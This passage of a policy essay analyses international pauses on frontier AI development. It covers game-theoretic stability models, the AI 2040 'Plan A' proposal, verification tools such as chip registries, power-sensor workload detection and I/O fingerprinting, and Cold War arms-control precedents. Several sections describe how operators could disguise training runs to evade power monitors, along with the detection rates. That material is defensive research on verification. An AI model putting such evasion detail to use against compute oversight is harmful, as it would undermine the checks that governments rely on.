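Barnett expects fear to have the opposite effect, arguing that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development will probably be worried enough to enforce the same limit on others. The disagreement is mostly about what enforcement means. Gan's only punishment is to restart, which adds a second dangerous programme to the first. Barnett's penalties could, in extreme cases, include military force to disrupt the cheat's programme. Fear makes a government more willing to stop a race but less willing to join one, so an agreement that relied only on the threat to restart would be weakest when both countries thought the danger was greatest. Penalties that don't speed up AI, such as cutting off a cheat's supply of chips or trade, would avoid this problem, provided they worked fast enough.

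### How far to trust the model

The dates depend heavily on values that Gan had to invent. If strategic control is worth 6 instead of 4, the last month in which the pause can hold falls from 18.9 to about 12. If it is worth 3, the pause can last until about month 30. The finding that the window shrinks as computing power grows is much more reliable than any of these dates.

The assumed price of monitoring may be too high. At *η* = 27, each country starts by spending more than half of its gain from the pause on watching the other. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that the initial equipment would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, the cost of monitoring will hardly limit the agreement.

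But Gan counts only financial costs. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival can also threaten a country's own security. If a government in Gan's example considered this exposure as bad as paying the full price of monitoring, its total burden would double, and no agreement would be possible.

In the game, every finding is true and public, but real inspectors would raise false alarms. In a rough calculation, an assumed 1% chance each month that a false alarm ends the pause and starts a race adds up to a 30% chance over 36 months, and lowers the expected payoff from pausing from 2.5 to about 2.0. The countries would then need a response window of about 19 months, but they have only 12 at the start. Rules for checking an alarm before acting on it could therefore be as important as finding breakouts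 quickly, although checking also uses up some of the window.

Inspectors could also miss a programme entirely. If a cheating country has more than about a 35% chance of finding a site that inspectors would never discover, no amount of monitoring that both countries would pay for will deter it from cheating, even on the first day. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that, if a country actively hides its facilities, nobody can rule out sites with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett gives the same range for the number of chips needed to train a frontier model. Kokotajlo replies that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. This is a good answer while the open projects are still advancing, but weaker during a full pause, when a covert project only has to catch up with models that have stopped improving.

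Gan's assumption about what a breakout achieves may be too pessimistic. In the simulations, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader's frozen models. But even if the leader waits out all 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower, once ahead, has nothing left to copy. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's laboratories.

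The game also has only two players, who decide once. A pause would be harder to sustain with more players, but regular renewals could help, since a country that expects to gain from later rounds has more to lose by cheating now. Even if monitoring is cheap and the threat to restart is credible, racing remains an equilibrium, because each government will cheat if it expects the other to.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

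In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a much longer pause. The group recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict that governments will follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They declare their computing power, stop new training for a time and then let AI advance at a pace both accept. In 2035 they pause AI development at the level of top human experts, then restart it in 2040. Kokotajlo would extend the pause indefinitely if researchers still didn't know how to make a superintelligence safe.

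The main alternative is a full stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and dangerous research until AI can advance without catastrophic risk. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* treats this as a serious option but warns that a full stop could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. It adds that people who expect a deal to be stable have more reason to prefer the full stop.

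Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives two more reasons to use the time quickly. It expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips, but a country could use the hidden 1.5% to build a dangerous AI after more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms could also eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous model. Like Gan, *Introducing Plan A* holds that a pause can last only so long, but it puts the limit in decades.

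Five years is more than three times Gan's 18.9 months, but computing power would grow much more slowly during Plan A's pause. In the group's scenario, it grows by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, compared with a factor of four in Gan's example. At the middle of that range, it would grow tenfold in five years, which takes about 20 months in Gan's example. Judged by computing growth alone, Plan A's pause would come close to lasting the full five years, and matched safety research or cheaper monitoring might make up the difference.

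Other parts of the plan would shorten the response window. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, and China would nearly catch up in computing power, so the two countries would be close to equal. They would also pause at a level of AI that, in Gan's model, makes research ten times as fast as it is when the example's pause begins.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that Plan A would make a breakdown of the pause far more dangerous. Under the plan, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also start using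 all the published algorithms that regulators had banned. Inspectors might be too late if they took even a few days to report a breakout.

Plan A proposes to keep a pause stable through a threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the new data centres would be destroyed, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. This would remove much of the extra danger, if a government were willing to do it.

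Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy a cheater's data centres would keep a pause stable. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own, along with much of the economy that depends on them. It would also end up further behind, because each country would keep some older chips in storage and the United States would have far more of them. China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. Davidson thinks the threat would work only if both countries remained convinced that an intelligence explosion was unacceptably dangerous, and that conviction could fade as presidents and public opinion change. Gan's threat to restart development has the opposite weakness, since it fails if a race looks too dangerous. A treaty that allowed both responses might hold under a wider range of beliefs, but either response would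 have to be fast.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone had checked it. False alarms are also more likely than under nuclear deterrence. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi gives in. One of the plan's authors replied that even a deal this loose would be better than none.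 That may be true, but two governments would probably want to know how they would settle disputes before giving each other the power to wreck their economies.

Davidson leans towards limiting chips instead of software. The two countries would ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. In Gan's model, the catch-up time stops falling if computing power stops growing, so this would remove the main reason the pause expires. One drawback is that secret projects can copy an algorithm more easily than a data centre. Another is that AI that improves through more computing power may be easier to understand and control than AI that improves through better algorithms. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but notes that governments could add chips later far more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them. This is a good reason to limit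 chips early, while both countries are still learning how well they can detect cheating.

Kokotajlo's group estimates a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Losing the ability to pause

Gan counts time from the start of the pause, but Barnett argues that governments may already be running out of time to start one. Barnett's proposed agreement would ban training above a set amount of computing, move most AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade. People could still use existing models.

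Better algorithms would undermine such a ban. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 chips in two years at the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, and three chips at the fastest. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, and the search would eventually become hopeless. Barnett therefore thinks that any pause of more than a few months needs limits on research. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but its requirement that companies publish their research would help secret projects too.

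Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could undo each one.

| How easily governments could undo it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible (5) | Better algorithms, a dangerous model that someone has already trained, the release of autonomous AI |
| Difficult (6) | Chips that nobody can trace, training spread over many small sites, an economy that depends on AI |
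| Reversible (4) | Company lobbying, refusal to allow inspections, unwillingness to enforce limits |

Three of the four reversible problems are political and all five of the nearly permanent ones are technical, though these ratings are one researcher's judgements and some of the dangers are speculative. A government that refuses inspections in 2027 can allow them in 2029, but it can't take back an algorithm that other countries have already learned. If both governments wait until they are frightened enough to sign, they could therefore end up with an agreement they can no longer enforce.

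Barnett recommends that governments prepare now, without yet stopping anything, by finding out where AI chips are, funding devices that monitor their use, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. Barnett also recommends keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. The United States or China could start on most of this alone, but the export controls could backfire. If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that such controls push China to build its own chip industry, inspectors would have more factories to watch.

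## How each side could check the other

Barnett's advice to locate AI chips now is one part of verification, which means checking that a rival keeps its promises. How hard this is depends mostly on what the rival has promised. Anyone can see that a company has published a model's weights, but few people outside a laboratory know whether its staff are working on better algorithms. The table ranks four possible commitments from easiest to hardest to check.

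| Commitment | What a state declares | Who checks | What a finding proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to publish dangerous weights | Which models the promise covers | Anyone with an internet connection | Somebody released the model | Who released it, and who has private copies |
| Not to keep large data centres outside the agreement | Sites, owners and numbers of chips | Satellite analysts, then inspectors | The state left out a large site | What the chips there do, and where the smaller sites are |
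| Not to train above an agreed limit | The work that each group of chips does | Inspectors with records, sensors or special hardware | The chips did undeclared work | Whether the resulting model is dangerous |
| Not to research better algorithms | Researchers and their projects | Interviewers, whistleblowers and spies | One person or team broke the rule | Whether others are doing the same |

Neither side would need inspectors to check a promise not to publish model weights. If a Chinese company released a model's weights, Americans could download them the same day and test whether the model exceeded the agreed limit. But the promise does little about accidents or military use, because it doesn't limit what either side trains in private.

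### Finding the data centres and the chips

Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which software correctly identified every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. It missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, and a site that small looks like any other building.

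Inspectors would therefore need a list of the chips that already exist, and nobody has a complete one. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but a separate Epoch AI project, which looked only for large sites, located about 15% of the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on how many chips someone could be hiding, not an estimate of how many have been smuggled.

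Smuggled chips, about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's estimate, make the list of chips harder to complete. Barnett points out that they may have no formal records, so the Chinese government might be unable to declare them all even if it wanted to. Their owners would also have to admit how they got them, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. Both governments may also be unwilling to list the chips in their military data centres.

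Inspectors can also be fooled on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. An inspector who only reads serial numbers can miss such dummies, so inspectors also have to check that the machines work.

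New chips are much easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory, although China's own chipmakers would have to accept this too.

Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could have several such checks working within about a year. A central registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Officials could then pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A third check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. Developing the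 software would cost under $1 million, and running the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, and a determined owner can distort the timings.

With a reliable list, inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for the number of randomly chosen chips they need to examine:

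$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-M/N)}$$

Here *N* is the number of chips on the list, *M* is the number that someone has altered, and *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one altered chip. If 10,000 of the 20.2 million chips on the list have been altered, examining about 4,650 gives a 90% chance. No sample from the list can include a chip that its owner never declared.

### Telling training from other work

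An agreement might let a data centre run existing models for customers but not train new ones. Inspectors would then have to tell the two apart. During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data and then update the model's weights, which gives their electricity use a recognisable pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded the chip as it trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised the training in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without prior examples of them, and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule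 raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would lose time even if they worked.

The method in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, needs no examples of training. Inspectors record a chip's supply current while it does its declared work, and the monitor later raises an alarm if the current departs from that pattern. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. They would also have to supervise the first recording closely, because if the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden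 training without any sign of a fault.

Putting one meter on a whole building's power supply may be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, have tried this only in simulation. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing a model needed to reach the same quality by 93% to 267%. Other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm could set off the alarm, and real data centres may be messier than simulated ones.

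These sensors can show that chips are training something, but inspectors need records to find out what. A developer could store the code, data and intermediate versions of a model, and inspectors could rerun random pieces of the training on secure computers to see whether they get the same result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes also comparing the records with power-meter readings. If the readings show that a data centre did far more computing than its records explain, the operator has left something out.

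*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would make such records hard to falsify. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, of everything that passes. The inspecting state would receive only the fingerprints. Later it could pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of revealing it. The device exists only as a design. Its inventors think a demonstration model would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a modest sum for parts. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out over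 the monitored cables, but would not directly prevent the work.

Small sites remain a problem for all these methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider exempting clusters that are too small for large training runs, but warn that developers are getting better at spreading one run over many sites. They add that today's chips for running models should not be exempted as a class because they are still too useful for training.

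### Testing a model without seeing it

A treaty might also require that a model pass a safety test before its developer releases it. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the tester doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. Some chips have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read, and that area can issue a signed statement of which program it ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used such hardware to build a prototype in which each side learns only the result.

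This works if both sides trust the chip. Beijing might suspect a back door in an American-designed chip, and Washington in a Chinese one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design and manufacture. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could show, without relying on the chip, that a test ran correctly, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that such proofs still take far too much computing for models with tens of billions of parameters.

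There is also disagreement about what a test result means. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, whereas no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour by AI before it happens. This is a good reason not to base a treaty on a promise that models will be safe, but a weaker objection to limits on chips or training, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

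### Research that leaves little trace

A researcher working on a new algorithm may need only a computer and some colleagues to discuss it with. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the field, so a secret programme that hired many of them might attract notice. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state won't readily let foreigners question the staff of a classified laboratory.

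Whistleblowers could reveal some violations that other checks miss. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%, but with ten it is under 10%. Whistleblowing will therefore become a weaker check as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know about a violation.

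### When inspection exposes too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the conflict between openness and security. In the model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned.

If the second state relies only on spies and satellites, the first condition is

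$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \delta\lambda V - k$$

In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *V* is what the cheating state gains from success compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *δ* makes future gains count for less. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

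If *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *V* = 30 and *k* = 0.5, and we ignore the discount, the chance of detection has to be at least 17%. If satellites and spies provide only a 10% chance, the first state has to admit inspectors. If the inspectors raise the chance to 30% but also learn enough about the first state's bases to make an attack attractive, the inspections that make the agreement verifiable would also give the other state a reason to break it.

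Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

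For AI, some disclosures are much riskier than others. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are, so declaring them gives away little. A list of smaller sites would be more useful to a rival planning sabotage. Model weights are the hardest case because a spy who copies them has the finished product, whereas one who photographs a missile still has to build it.

The usual reply is to collect less information. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would send the inspecting state fingerprints instead of data. It would also split the light in the outgoing cable so that the inspected state could confirm that nothing else was leaving. Power sensors also reveal much less than a visit, though a fast one may reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Their own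 method worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, which suggests that inspectors could use a much slower sensor. A meter for a whole building could be slower still.

Narrow checks like these should make routine monitoring acceptable to more governments. They help less after an alarm, when the rival will want to look inside and the accused state will have the same reasons to refuse as before. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on what an inspector may see after an alarm and what happens if the accused state refuses.

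### Baker's lessons from nuclear inspections

Baker studied agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each type of agreement has had no known major failure. This record is encouraging, but few states are known to have attempted serious cheating under these systems, so it is not a severe test of them.

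Weaker inspection systems have failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally concentrated its inspections on sites that states had declared. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from those sites, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspections missed. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to declared ones. After Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the programme, dozens of states agreed to let inspectors visit a much wider range of places. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the early IAEA inspections.

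Baker nevertheless recommends starting with a limited system, provided governments can easily expand it. The IAEA began with research reactors and later expanded to every declared nuclear facility. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. The New START treaty of 2010 also protected secrets by letting inspectors count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design.

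Inspecting large data centres looks manageable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, so the same number of inspections would have covered each one at least twice a year. There are probably more data centres of that size now, but many of them contain few AI chips.

The speed of verification is a bigger worry. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest system had undeclared nuclear activities. If states had only six or seven months to respond to a violation of an AI pause, evaluations that slow would come too late.

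### What governments could check now

The United States and China could already check a promise not to publish certain models and watch each other's largest data centres by satellite. They could also set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly. Baker and colleagues rate these as the most readily available methods, but don't know how well they would work against a state that wanted to hide something.

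Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a chip registry, random recalls and location checks would take about a year to prepare. They designed these measures for American export controls, however, and a registry that Beijing also trusted would take longer to negotiate. Even then, it would cover new chips much better than old ones.

Limits on training need the most technical preparation. Power sensors have worked on single chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both external devices and features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress. Chips that measure and report their own computing are further away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip companies to develop them, and another four years before enough are in use. If the companies started in January 2027, enough would be in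 use between the middle of 2032 and the beginning of 2035. That would be too late for the agreement the AI Futures Project imagines in 2029, but perhaps just in time for the pause it imagines in 2035.

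## When past rivals followed, ignored or exploited one-sided restraint

Governments will have to make some choices about AI before they can reliably verify what their rivals are doing. One option is for a state to hold back first and see whether its rival does the same.

### Osgood's proposal

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One state announces a conciliatory step and carries it out without waiting for a promise from its rival. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that the step should be small enough to reverse safely, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival takes a comparable step, the first state takes a bigger one. If it doesn't, the first state can go back to what it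 was doing before.

A state that simply disarms alone depends on its rival's goodwill. Under GRIT, a state keeps its ability to retaliate and takes larger risks only after its rival has taken some too.

The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported Osgood's argument that the arms race itself gave grounds for hope, because it had taught the great powers to respond to each other's moves. Horowitz's *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes the political scientist Mulford Sibley, who likewise pointed out that each side had built up the arms race through unilateral steps, without negotiation. But a rival's restraint is usually safe to ignore, unlike its new missiles. The psychologist Lee Ross also found that people value a concession less simply because an opponent has offered it.

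President Kennedy tried something close to GRIT in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union matched the halt, and the two countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August. But Kennedy announced in the same speech that test-ban talks would soon open in Moscow, so the halt alone may not explain the treaty.

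Five other cases had more varied results. The limits on missile defences were mutual from the start, which makes them a useful comparison for the other four.

| Case | What the state gave up | Cost | Could the rival see it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (US, 1969) | All offensive biological weapons | Low, because it kept its nuclear weapons | Partly | A convention in 1972 and a secret Soviet programme |
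| Nuclear tests (USSR, 1985–87) | All tests for about 19 months | Disputed | Mostly, with seismometers | More than 20 American tests, then talks |
| Short-range nuclear weapons (US, 1991) | All ground-launched ones, and those on ships and attack submarines | Low, with some savings | Partly | Soviet cuts announced eight days later |
| Missile defences (US and USSR, 1972) | All but two sites each | Moderate | Yes, by satellite | Limits that lasted 30 years |
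| CFC aerosols (US, 1978) | Most spray cans that used CFCs | Low, because substitutes were cheap | Yes | Slow talks, then a treaty in 1987 |

### Why Bush got an answer and Gorbachev did not

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, and offered to extend the halt if the United States joined. Ronald Reagan's administration never did, but Gorbachev still renewed the halt several times, until an American test in February 1987. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) examine why the administration did not join.

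The timing made the offer look self-serving. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a mutual halt would keep the Americans from catching up. The suspicion had some basis, since a 1986 Soviet paper discussed how test limits could hold back American work on space weapons. American officials also remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later. Gorbachev announced the halt publicly the day after writing to Reagan, which the American diplomat Jack Matlock called typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement.

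Better monitoring would probably not have persuaded Reagan to stop nuclear testing. American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986, with Moscow's permission, but the United States kept testing. Reagan had concluded that the country needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

President George H. W. Bush had much more success with one-sided restraint. On September 27, 1991, he announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove others from ships and attack submarines, take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He asked Moscow to take similar steps but said the United States would act regardless. On October 5, Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, take 503 long-range missiles off alert and retire three more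 missile submarines.

Bush had sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. This probably helped, but conditions were also much better than in 1985, and Gorbachev had his own reasons to want the cuts. Both countries had largely finished modernising their forces and had just signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons. The Soviet Union was nearly bankrupt, and one of its officials estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. A failed coup in August had also given both governments reason to worry about who controlled Soviet warheads.

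A step that had failed once could also succeed later. Gorbachev's reply included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time members of Congress responded with a bill to stop American tests, and Bush signed it in October 1992. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States has kept to its moratorium ever since.

The 1991 exchange gained speed by leaving out inspections and legally binding limits, and short-range nuclear weapons still have no such limits.

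### Restraint that could be checked and restraint that could not

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. His science advisers had told him that the weapons acted slowly and unpredictably, did not store well and had little use on the battlefield. The United States also had a large nuclear arsenal, and Nixon kept its chemical weapons. He faced protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and officials feared that biological weapons would spread to more countries.

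The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but it dropped this demand in 1971. That August, the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts of a biological weapons convention. The United States began destroying its biological weapons the same year and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted weapons facility. States began signing the convention in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no inspections.

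The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work was done inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

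This is the clearest case of a rival exploiting restraint, but how much the American decision contributed is uncertain. The Soviet programme was already decades old by 1969. A senior Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever the United States did to prove them. If so, some Soviet officials may have thought they were keeping up with a hidden American programme. The United States lost little military security because its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. A country that had one-sidedly given up its main deterrent would have been in serious danger.

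The limits on missile defences held up much better. In 1967 the Johnson administration urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit such systems, and he refused. The United States then began building its own, which the Senate approved by one vote in 1969. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on May 26, 1972. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site each. Supporters of the American system argued that building it had given Moscow a reason to bargain. That explanation is plausible and runs against Osgood's advice, though the Soviet Union also wanted to avoid an expensive competition.

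Each side checked compliance with the treaty mainly by satellite, and the treaty forbade interference with those satellites. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years but admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. Satellites could detect a building that large, but they couldn't show what scientists were growing in a Biopreparat laboratory.

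In 1976 the United States went further than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required by shutting its only missile-defence site, a few months after the site became fully operational. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The closure did little harm, because 100 interceptors could not have stopped an attack with thousands of warheads. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

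### How Montreal made it costly to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and electronics factories. In 1974 two chemists showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, at little cost. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites an estimate that the substitutes later saved American consumers $165 million a year.

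Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar measures, but the European Community did not. Negotiations on a treaty began in 1981 and soon stalled. The United States wanted international controls that started with aerosols, which it had already restricted, while the Europeans preferred a cap on production capacity. Two later events helped break the deadlock. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said it could sell substitutes in volume within five years with the right incentives. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. The American ban may have made later American proposals more credible, but it did not by itself persuade the Europeans to follow.

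The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members were later to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members, as well as imports from them of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They would also consider restricting imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

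These rules reduced what a country could gain by staying out. Suppose a country earns a profit of 100 from exports that depend on CFCs and would have to spend 30 to switch to substitutes. If one customer responsible for 20 of that profit refuses the goods, the country does better to accept the loss. Once customers responsible for 60 have joined the treaty, it does better to switch. Each new member shrinks the market outside the treaty and gives the remaining countries more reason to join, an effect the OECD calls an accelerator factor.

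South Korea seems to have faced roughly this choice. By 1990 it made 52% of the CFCs it used and could probably have become self-sufficient. But in 1989 it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics, mostly products that members might one day refuse to import. It joined in 1992. India and China held out despite the trade pressure because they wanted help with the cost of switching. Richer members set up a fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million when the two countries joined. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. The United States cut its use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from 364,000 tons in 1986 to none by 1994, while China's use almost doubled to 90,900 tons.

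A trade ban that one country imposes alone lacks most of these advantages. The exporter can sell to everyone else, and it may see the ban as ordinary protectionism, especially if the importer doesn't put matching limits on its own companies. The Montreal Protocol's members were also cutting their own production, and the treaty let them keep importing from a non-member that had met the same limits and supplied data to prove it. An American ban on every Chinese model would have no such exemption. It might still limit leakage from American safety rules, but it would do little to persuade Beijing to adopt similar ones.

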